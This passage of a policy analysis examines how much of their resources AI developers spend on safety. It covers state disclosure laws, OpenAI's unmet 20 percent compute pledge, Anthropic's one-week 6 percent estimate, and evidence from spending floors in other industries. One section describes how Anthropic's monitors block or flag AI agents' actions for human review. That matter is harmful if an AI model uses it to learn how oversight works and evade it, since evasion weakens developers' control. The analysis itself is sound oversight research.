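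The reported share is not quite the share of computing that goes to safety. Suppose AI agents working on their own use $88 million of the $220 million worth of computing power that Company X devotes to safety. If the reported share means autonomous work as a fraction of all safety computing, it is 40 percent, which doesn't measure how much computing goes to safety. If it means a fraction of all R&D computing, it is 1.6 percent, which is at least a minimum for the safety share. ARI would leave such measurement rules to the regulator. If developers also had to report the total computing in each category, the report would disclose their safety resources with very little extra work.

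### Spending on AI R&D as a legal threshold

Some proposals use AI R&D spending to decide which companies a law covers. Anthropic's would apply to developers that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. It would therefore cover a start-up that trained such models and spent $1.5 billion a year on AI R&D but had no revenue, even though the main duties in all three states would not apply to such a company.

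Any such test needs a legal definition of AI R&D, which is also the denominator of the safety share. Anthropic's proposed rules on who is covered do not define it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's federal proposal, which gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how the thresholds would be defined or measured.

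The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, does define AI spending, as all amounts attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on this over the past 36 months and had revenue above $50 million, and "very large" if it has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion. Company X, at $9 billion a year, would be very large. The start-up without revenue would be neither, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds.

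The definition sensibly includes security and evaluation, since R in the safety share contains S. But its timing is difficult, because it counts money when a company pays or owes it, even if accountants would spread the cost over several years. Suppose Company X buys $6 billion of chips that last four years and uses 55 percent of them for R&D. Under the bill's wording, $3.3 billion would probably count immediately, while ordinary depreciation would give $825 million a year. The 36-month window reduces the difference somewhat, but a safety share calculated for a single year could change a lot.

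A crude definition matters less for a threshold than for a safety share. Company X is so far above $1 billion that no plausible way of counting would exempt it, and only companies near the threshold have much reason to dispute the definition. With a safety share, every dollar moved into or out of R changes the result for every company. Still, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to know its total at the start of each month, so it would already have one of the two figures needed to calculate the share.

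The first version of New York's RAISE Act used thresholds for spending on training, both for a single model and in total, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Amendments replaced them with a $500 million revenue test, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. ARI would return to a spending test, covering developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

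### Whether to add resource disclosure

Adding a resource figure to the state laws would take little extra work, because they already identify the companies, give them someone to report to and punish false statements. Regulators could compare a company's framework with the resources behind it. If Company X promised thorough testing while the share of its resources going to safety fell from 7 to 4 percent in a year, a regulator would have a good reason to ask why. A number is also closer than a written description to the standardised, objective disclosure that New York's legislature wanted.

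The main argument against requiring developers to disclose the share of their resources that goes to safety is that a misleading figure can be worse than none. Without common definitions, readers would reward the company that defined safety most broadly, and its rivals would soon broaden their own definitions. The share also measures only effort, whereas the risk assessments that the laws already require at least address danger.

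Confidentiality is a weaker objection, because a regulator can receive sensitive figures in private, as it already does with summaries of internal use. The problem of definitions is more serious, but regulators are more likely to solve it by collecting and comparing figures than by waiting for a perfect definition. A confidential report to New York's office that lists money, staff time and computing power separately would be a reasonable start, and the office could decide later what to publish.

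Congress might prevent this. A draft federal law from June 2026 would have overridden the three states' frontier safety laws for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The penalties would also need attention, because a company that badly wanted to keep its figures secret might choose to pay them. After fining Company X $1 million for a first violation, New York could fine it up to $3 million for each later one, which is about half a percent of what the company spends on safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only each state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so a customer who relied on a false safety share could not sue for them.

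| Instrument | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and model reports | public | public | public; framework from 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | office in Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency |
| Registration and fees | none | same office | same agency |
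| Independent audit | none | none | public and state, redacted, from 2028 |
| Safety money, staff or computing power | not required | not required | not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

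## What developers have disclosed about their safety resources

Neither the EU nor any American state requires developers to publish their safety resources, so outsiders know only what companies volunteer and what employees tell journalists. Two figures have come out this way. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety project, and Anthropic found that safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D computing power during one week in July 2026.

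### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

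Computing power was central to the plan because the team wanted to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast numbers of chips to scale up its work. The team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts against misuse, bias and disinformation, so the 20 percent was a minimum for one kind of safety research rather than for all of the company's safety work.

OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then and doubled its stock every year. The promise would cover 20,000 chips, which would be 20 percent of the stock in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth.

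The words "over the next four years" were less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year. In the example, 20 percent a year is 20,000 chips running for four years, while 5 percent a year is 5,000.

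### Whether OpenAI kept it

OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. It got far less in OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

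Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. But they all agreed that the team received far less than 20 percent, and Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

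This is strong evidence that the team did not get the chips, but slightly weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had promised the computing power for work on a problem rather than to a team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have argued that other teams' work counted. It could also have argued that most of the chips would come later, since more than three of the four years remained. Neither argument is very convincing, because a company that planned to catch up later would have had little reason to keep refusing the team's requests.

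No outsider could have settled the question without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it had since used on the problem, what work counted, and the schedule. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of this. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in response to Leike that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones, which is a reasonable position but doesn't answer the question about computing power.

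### Anthropic's one-week measurement

Anthropic's figure is the more useful of the two because it measures something the company had already done. Anthropic published it on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. The company proposed three measurements that would help the public follow AI development: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

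IT之家 reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D computing power went to safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. Measured by computing power, Anthropic would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach the one-third that Bengio and others have called for.

The 6 percent figure depends heavily on how Anthropic sorted its work. The company did not count research that improved both safety and capabilities as safety work, nor did it count the computing power for safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore calls the figure a conservative estimate.

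The omissions could be large. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, adding the screening programs raises the safety share from 6 to 11 percent. Including joint work could raise it more. If a tenth of Anthropic's R&D computing power served both safety and other purposes, counting all of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 16 percent. Anthropic's rule is stricter and close to what Westover and Sheffield recommend.

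Anthropic's figure is more believable because it excludes the joint work and the classifiers. A company that wanted to impress people could have included both and announced a number in the teens or higher. However, Anthropic's staff decided which projects were purely about safety, and no outsider had checked their decisions when the figure came out. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and warns that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification.

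Safety's share of computing power also leaves out salaries. If Company X raised that share from 4 to 6 percent, it would spend $740 million on safety, or about 8 percent of its budget. Anthropic may likewise spend more than 6 percent of its budget on safety, but it has not published the staff costs needed to check this.

### Why a week is not a year

A developer's safety teams may need many more chips in the weeks before a release, when they test the new model, and fewer when a large training run takes up most of the company's computing power.

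Suppose a developer's R&D computing power stays constant all year, and it devotes 4 percent of that to safety for 42 weeks and 14 percent during ten weeks of testing. Its annual average would be about 6 percent, but a measurement from a single week would give either 4 or 14 percent, depending on the week. A company that found a 6 percent share, as Anthropic did in July, could therefore have an annual share well below or well above that.

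A company that publishes figures for a single week can choose a flattering one. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a rule that required only one week of figures a year would encourage companies to do so. Reporting all 52 weeks would remove the problem and should cost little for a company that already tracks how it uses its computing power.

Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. A slowdown would presumably free chips from capabilities work, and some could go to safety. Even without an agreement, a July figure may soon be out of date. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

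### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 percent for the same week, but news reports differ on what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety received about 12 percent of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D, the work that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12 percent of all R&D computing power.

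If IT之家 is right, safety's share of computing power was twice as high in Anthropic's AI-driven research (12 percent) as in its R&D overall (6 percent). AI-driven research could then have used at most half of the R&D computing power, because at that level its safety work alone would account for the full 6 percent. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining computing power would be only 4 percent.

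If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent figure does not measure safety resources. IT之家's report is much more detailed, which is a reason to believe it. But EconoTimes also notes that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of computing power available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would first want to know the agents' current share. Until it is clear which report is right, it would be a mistake to quote 12 percent as a safety share.

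The 12 percent is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate measures Claude's role in research work, not chips. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. To make the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

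### Anthropic's figures on oversight

The oversight measurements may be more informative about safety than the 6 percent figure. A monitoring system checks what Anthropic's AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August 2026 it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in every 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

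Those 50 transcripts are a safety resource too, since people spend time reading them. Anthropic could double the number to 100 without visibly changing its safety share, because reading transcripts uses few chips and little staff time compared with the rest of its R&D. Yet the extra reviews might catch a dangerous agent that the company would otherwise miss. A developer could also raise its safety share by several points with expensive experiments that never caught anything. The number of human reviews is probably more useful than the safety share for judging whether Anthropic supervises its agents properly, provided the automatic system sends people the right transcripts.

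### The securities filing and the benefit report

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. A safety budget in such an application would be more credible than one in a blog post, because American investors can sue over materially false statements in the application. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This duty doesn't set a level of spending, so it would be hard to use it to challenge any particular safety budget.

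American accounting rules require companies to report their total R&D spending but have no category for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the filing. They include $131 billion in hand and commitments to buy about $800 billion of computing power, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz is interested enough in safety that he would likely have mentioned such a figure, so the filing probably does not contain one. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety.

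Even a small share of the $800 billion in computing contracts would be a large sum. If Anthropic used 55 percent of that computing power for R&D, as in Gan's reference case, and 6 percent of the R&D portion for safety, safety research would get about $26 billion worth of computing power over the life of the contracts. Both percentages could change a great deal in that time, so this figure is only an illustration.

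Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, would be another natural place to disclose the share of its resources spent on safety. In it, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law, but these are outcomes rather than amounts of resources. The president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work, and mentions that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That result is useful, but it does not show how much Anthropic spends on safety.

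### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published a measured safety share. Anthropic's 6 percent can therefore be compared only with the one-third request. It looks low by that comparison, but it could be the highest share in the industry.

This is a good reason for a company not to go first. If Company X published its 7 percent, journalists could compare it with the one-third request but not with its rivals' figures, and a rival with 2 percent would avoid criticism by staying silent. A disclosure rule would remove the advantage of silence by making every company report at once. Lifland argues that verified reports would also benefit companies, because they could credibly show how they use their chips. That would mainly help a company with a good figure, but once several had published theirs, readers would start to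 wonder about the companies that had not.

### Counts and surveys by outsiders

Without figures from the companies, outsiders can count safety staff. One OpenAI safety team had about 25 members in May 2024, but that number is a poor measure of the company's safety staff because it excludes the people working on the safety of ChatGPT. It also went out of date quickly. OpenAI moved all of the team's members to other jobs, and Kahn reports that at least six safety researchers from other teams had left in the preceding months.

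Counting job titles has similar problems. Suppose only 180 of Company X's 300 safety staff have "safety" or "alignment" in their titles, because the others work as security engineers or data scientists. An outsider who counted titles would conclude that 9 percent of research staff work on safety, instead of 15 percent. If Company X later added those words to the other titles, the count would rise to 15 percent without anyone changing what they do.

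Outsiders have also counted safety papers. Bengio and others cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI papers are about safety, but that figure covers the whole field, not any one company.

A third approach is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites each company to "showcase additional information" about how it manages the risks of advanced AI, and the experts take the answers into account. The answers can reveal practices that a company has not described elsewhere. But companies that know they will be graded have an incentive to present themselves well. The grades also cover overall safety practices rather than resources, so a company with clear policies and a small safety budget could earn a good one.

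Surveys of a company's own staff may be no better. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff about using its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. Its earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

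Surveying researchers about what fraction of their time goes to safety would have some of the same problems. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could truthfully answer 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether that work counts as safety.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators embedded in a company could check its figures. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

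The evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices and report incidents. Their remit also covers how computing power is divided, including the 6 percent figure, which no evaluator appears to have confirmed so far.

METR's first assessment under the new terms examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it also shows how much outsiders can learn from such work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

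METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which makes the redactions less damaging. They still can't judge for themselves whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, which matters because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

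A safety share might survive this process better than research results do. Rivals could learn a lot from Anthropic's total computing power or a list of its experiments, but very little from confirmation that the 6 percent figure was accurate. METR could examine the records, confirm or correct the percentage, and keep the underlying amounts secret. Readers would have to trust METR's judgement on which projects counted as safety work, but that would be better than relying on the company alone.

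OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, which may or may not cover how OpenAI divides its chips. An assessor with access to the old budgets could still work out how much computing power OpenAI gave to the problem it had promised 20 percent.

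### Where the figures disagree

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised by OpenAI in 2023 | chips secured by July 2023, for one research problem | no schedule and no reporting |
| Far below 20%, according to Kahn's sources | chips that one team received by May 2024 | anonymous sources, other teams left out |
| 6%, measured by Anthropic in 2026 | R&D computing power for work on safety alone | one week, sorted by the company itself |
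| 1–3%, cited by Bengio and others in 2024 | share of AI publications about safety | not a measure of budgets |

The only real conflict is between OpenAI's promise and the accounts of Kahn's sources. The sources are more believable because several people agreed on the shortfall and the company offered no figures of its own. The other numbers differ mostly because they measure different things. For example, Anthropic could be devoting 6 percent of its R&D computing power to safety while a much larger share of its published papers is about safety.

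Self-reports are most useful when a company repeats them using the same method. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its measurements. If it found 3 percent in July 2027, down from 6, and still excluded joint work and classifiers, safety's share of its computing power would probably have halved, even if the original 6 percent was debatable. A year of weekly figures would be much stronger evidence, since a single week could mislead.

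## What spending floors and disclosure rules did in other industries

No government has imposed a spending floor for AI safety, so its effects can only be guessed from rules in other industries. India, the United States and China have each tied companies' spending to a percentage, and the United States has also required mine owners to disclose their safety records to investors. None of these industries closely resembles AI, but in each case economists had data from before and after the rule took effect, and usually a group of companies it did not cover.

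| Rule | Threshold | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| India, social spending, from 2014 | 2% of average profit | it must explain why |
| US, health insurers, from 2011 | 80% or 85% of premiums spent on care | it must refund the difference to customers |
| China, tax cut for R&D, 2008 rules | R&D of 3%, 4% or 6% of sales | it pays the ordinary tax rate |

### A floor that becomes a ceiling

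India's rule covers any company with very large sales, a very large net worth, or a yearly net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000). The company's board must set up a social responsibility committee and aim to spend 2 percent of average profit on causes such as education, health and the environment. Normal business spending and benefits for the company's own employees do not count. In the law's original form, a company that spent less than 2 percent only had to explain why. A company that gave no explanation faced a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150), plus 1,000 rupees for each further day without one.

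*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 to 2015. The share of covered companies reporting any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to uncovered ones, a large response to a small fine.

Part of the increase may come from better reporting. Most companies did not have to disclose social spending before the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna treated missing figures as zero. A company that had funded a school for years but first reported it in 2015 would therefore look like a new donor. When Dharmapala and Khanna used only reported figures, the law still appeared to raise spending by about 15 percent of the earlier average. A disclosure rule for AI safety would have the same problem in its first year, because there would be few earlier figures for comparison.

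The evidence on India's 100 largest companies is cleaner, because the securities regulator had made them report a year earlier. Complete figures exist for 55 of them that made a profit in both years:

| Social spending in the year before the law | Companies | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The ten companies that had been spending the most cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset two-fifths of the 8.5 billion rupees that the 45 low spenders added. Total spending by the 55 companies still rose by 16 percent, from 30.6 billion to 35.6 billion rupees.

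Ten companies over two years is weak evidence, and there was no comparison group because the law covered every large company. A company that had an unusually generous year in 2014 might have cut back anyway, but Dharmapala and Khanna doubt this explanation. If companies had simply been drifting back to the average of 1.15 percent, those between 1 and 2 percent should have reduced their spending, but they increased it. Many companies also spent almost exactly 2 percent in 2015, whereas their spending had been widely spread the year before. Economists call this bunching, and a drift back to the average would not produce it at the figure set by the law. The rule probably did lead some generous companies to spend less, but ten cases are too few to show how much less.

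Dharmapala and Khanna suggest several reasons. Before the law, a company could distinguish itself by spending 4 percent while its rivals spent nothing. Once the rivals spent 2 percent, it might have needed to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly, and may have decided that wasn't worth the money. Or managers may have taken the legal number as a sign of what was normal. Similarly, after the US Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million in 1993, some companies that had been paying their chief executives less raised the salary to $1 million.

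*India and Its Corporate Social Responsibility Mandate* (2019) reports that the number of companies spending above 2 percent grew over the law's first five years, which suggests that 2 percent did not become a lasting ceiling for every company. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the most generous companies could have cut back while more of the others rose above 2 percent.

A spending floor can lead a company to cut its safety spending only if the company is already above the floor. No AI developer is known to devote one-third of its AI R&D to safety, so a floor at that level would give no known developer room to cut back. A low floor is riskier. If a legislature required developers to devote 5 percent of R&D computing power to safety, Anthropic could reduce its July 2026 share of 6 percent and still comply, and it would have a harder time explaining to investors why it spent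 more than the law required.

Fast growth would also make the effect harder to notice. Suppose a developer spends 12 percent of its $9 billion R&D budget, or $1.08 billion, on safety, and a new law sets a floor of 10 percent. If the developer holds safety spending at $1.08 billion while total R&D grows by 20 percent to $10.8 billion, the share falls to exactly 10 percent. No one loses a job, and the company can truthfully say it has not cut safety spending.

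### Reaching the ratio without reaching the goal

American health insurers complied with a spending floor but did the opposite of what legislators hoped. Since 2011 an insurer has had to spend at least 80 percent of its premium income on medical care and improving its quality, or 85 percent for policies sold to large employers. The rest covers administration and profit. Regulators calculate this share separately for each state and type of customer, and an insurer that falls short refunds the difference. Insurers refunded about $1.1 billion for 2011.

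Congress wanted insurers to lower premiums, but an insurer can also raise the ratio of medical claims to premiums by letting claims rise. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims. It can reach 80 percent by cutting the premium to $90, which costs it $10 in revenue, or by letting claims rise to $80, which costs it $8. If it lets claims rise, it can also save money by bargaining less hard with hospitals.

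*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) shows that insurers met the rule mostly by letting claims rise. It uses records from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose ratios of claims to premiums had been too low in the five years before the rule with insurers that already complied. Among policies sold to individuals, the low-ratio insurers had been about 8 percentage points below the minimum on average, and the rule raised their ratios by about 7 points. Their claims costs rose by 7 percent over the period and by 11 percent in 2013. Premiums did not change significantly, although one version of the analysis showed a temporary fall in the first year. For policies sold to employers, where most insurers had been closer to compliance, claims rose by about 2 percent, but that estimate is imprecise.

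Other health reforms began at about the same time, and the low-ratio insurers were larger and faced less competition than the rest. But their costs had not been rising faster than other insurers' before 2011, and jumped as soon as the rule took effect. Cicala and colleagues also calculated that, for sicker new customers to explain the result, those customers would have had to be 42 percent more expensive than the old ones, even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, about the most the data allow.

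Some of the extra money may have paid for better coverage, which would benefit patients, and some may have gone to hospitals and doctors as higher prices. The data do not separate the two, but they do show that the ratio is a poor measure of the rule's success. The government agency in charge cited the higher ratios and the refunds as evidence that the rule worked. Both were real, but customers did not get the lower premiums that the rule was meant to produce.

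An AI spending floor would weaken the incentive to economise in a similar way. Suppose Company X spends exactly one-third of its AI R&D budget on safety, the minimum allowed, and finds a way to run the same tests for $100 million less. To stay at the floor, it has to spend the $100 million on other safety work or cut the rest of its AI R&D by $200 million. If it has useful safety projects that are unfunded, this is a good result, and better than anything the insurance rule achieved. If it doesn't, its managers have little reason to look for the saving, or to object when a supplier overcharges the safety team.

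This problem should also arise in AI, and it may be worse there. A patient notices whether an insurer pays for an operation, but people outside Company X have no similar way to observe its safety research unless the company publishes it.

Insurers already above 80 percent hardly changed their ratios, so there was no sign of the cutbacks seen in India. This is probably because their high ratios were never voluntary. Many were non-profits, which the rule did not cover, and others may have faced too much competition to keep a larger margin. An AI developer's spending above a floor would be mostly voluntary, so it would be closer to the Indian case.

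Insurers also did little to relabel administrative costs as care. They could count programmes to improve quality, such as efforts to prevent medical errors, towards the minimum, but these came to only about 1 percent of premiums. Together, the permitted accounting adjustments were worth just 2 percentage points more to insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds than to the others. A medical claim is hard to fake because a hospital or doctor receives the money. Relabelling would probably be easier for an AI developer, because much of its safety spending goes to its own staff and chips.

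### Relabelling

China's tax cut for high-tech companies is an example of a spending floor where the money stays inside the company. Qualifying companies pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. They have to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit, but the sharpest condition is on R&D. Since 2008, companies with sales above 200 million yuan have had to spend at least 3 percent of sales on R&D, and those with sales between 50 million and 200 million yuan at least 4 percent. The threshold for smaller companies was 6 percent until the government lowered it to 5 percent in 2016.

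Suppose a hypothetical manufacturer has sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million. If it spends 29 million on R&D, or 2.9 percent of sales, it pays 25 million in tax. Spending 1 million more on R&D would bring it to 3 percent and cut its tax bill by about 10 million, to about 15 million.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Large companies bunched at 3 percent, medium ones at 4 percent and small ones at 6 percent, with no bunching at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had little to gain before 2008 because their taxes were already low, and they started bunching only after a reform removed that advantage. This is strong evidence that a legal threshold can change reported spending.

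Chen and colleagues estimated how much reported R&D the tax cut added by fitting a smooth curve to the companies well away from each threshold and using it to predict how much R&D the others would have reported without the tax cut. In 2011, large companies near the threshold reported about 25 percent more R&D than predicted, medium ones 17 percent more and small ones 10 percent more.

Some of this was not new research. Chinese companies report R&D as part of administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Large companies that had just reached the 3 percent threshold reported other administrative expenses that were lower by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. These expenses should not have changed abruptly at the threshold if companies had simply done more research, so the obvious explanation is that they had moved some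 office costs into the R&D column. Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies also understated their sales to raise the ratio, probably because the tax office could compare sales with customers' invoices.

A few of these companies may have been correcting earlier accounts that counted real research as office costs. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a quarter of the drop came from such corrections, and their main results barely changed.

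In a model of companies' choices, relabelling (reporting other spending as R&D) made up an estimated 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating companies reported, on average. The share was about 4 percent for a company near the bottom of the range and 42 percent for one near the top, and it was highest at companies with few worthwhile research projects.

The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported R&D, so it understates how much of the *increase* was relabelled. If the invented manufacturer reports 30 million yuan of R&D and relabels the average share, about 7.3 million is relabelled and 22.7 million is real. If its real R&D grew by 16.4 percent, the median for participating companies in the model, it started from 19.5 million. Its reported R&D has then risen by 10.5 million, of which only 3.2 million is new research and the other 70 percent is relabelling. This is only a rough guide because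 it mixes an average with a median. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed only 30 percent of the increase to relabelling. The estimates depend on the model, but all of them are too large to ignore.

Relabelling is the effect most likely to carry over to AI, because so much of a developer's work serves both safety and capabilities. Suppose Company X spends $1.2 billion on training its models to follow instructions more reliably and has counted none of it as safety work. Reclassifying all of it would raise the company's safety resources from $630 million to $1.83 billion and its safety share from 7 to 20 percent, without any change in the work itself. The company could defend this more easily than the Chinese manufacturers could defend calling a business trip research. It would not be lying, since a model that follows instructions is safer in some respects.

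Harsher penalties would not necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues simulated larger tax cuts, companies did more real R&D, but relabelling also made up a larger share of what they reported. With the threshold at 6 percent, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised that share by almost 10 percentage points. A large fine for missing an AI safety floor would likewise give a developer more reason both to fund safety work and to stretch the definition of it.

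The same simulations offer some support for a floor that applies to only a few developers. Where relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce new research at a lower cost to the government than an ordinary tax credit for every company, because auditors can concentrate on the companies that claim to have crossed it. A regulator of AI developers would need to audit perhaps a dozen companies instead of thousands. However, the Chinese programme already included a special audit and companies still relabelled a lot, so auditors need a clear definition of what to reject as well as enough time to check.

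### Pressure from publicity

Disclosure rules are much less demanding than spending floors, and the best evidence for them comes from mining. American mine operators already had to report injuries and safety violations to the federal mine safety agency, which published the records on its website. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has also required operators registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat this information in their financial reports and to notify investors separately whenever an inspector finds an imminent danger.

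Mine safety records were already public, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could test whether it matters where a company publishes them. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, also reporting the records in financial reports reduced safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Labour productivity fell by 0.9 percent, presumably because safer work takes longer.

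The declines in injuries and citations support each other. Companies report injuries themselves, so a fall in reported injuries could mean they had begun to leave some out, but government inspectors issue the citations. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the decline. The data covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners, many more than there are AI developers.

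The pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company reported an imminent-danger order in its SEC filings, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median fall in the share price after a safety citation was also 1.4 percentage points larger. The same information was free on the website, but many investors apparently did not look there.

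*Is Public Equity Deadly?*, by Gilje and Wittry, finds that safety in coal mines gets much worse when listed companies own them. Mines that report to the SEC may therefore have had more room to improve than the comparison mines. This doesn't undermine the finding that disclosure made them safer, but privately owned mines might have responded less to disclosure.

Fines can reduce injuries more than disclosure does, but at a higher cost. After a 2006 law introduced penalties of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations in coal mines, injuries at mines that received one fell by 20 percent and productivity fell by 6 percent, according to *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020). The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. These results are not directly comparable with those for disclosure, because the fines applied to mines with especially serious violations,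 while the disclosure rule applied to good and bad mines alike. Still, disclosure appears to have achieved a worthwhile improvement at low cost.

AI developers should be at least as sensitive to publicity as mine owners. There are few AI developers, journalists follow them closely, and their staff can easily find jobs with a rival. The information would also be new, since almost nobody outside Company X knows what share of its resources goes to safety. Mine owners reacted even though the disclosed data was already available to investors.

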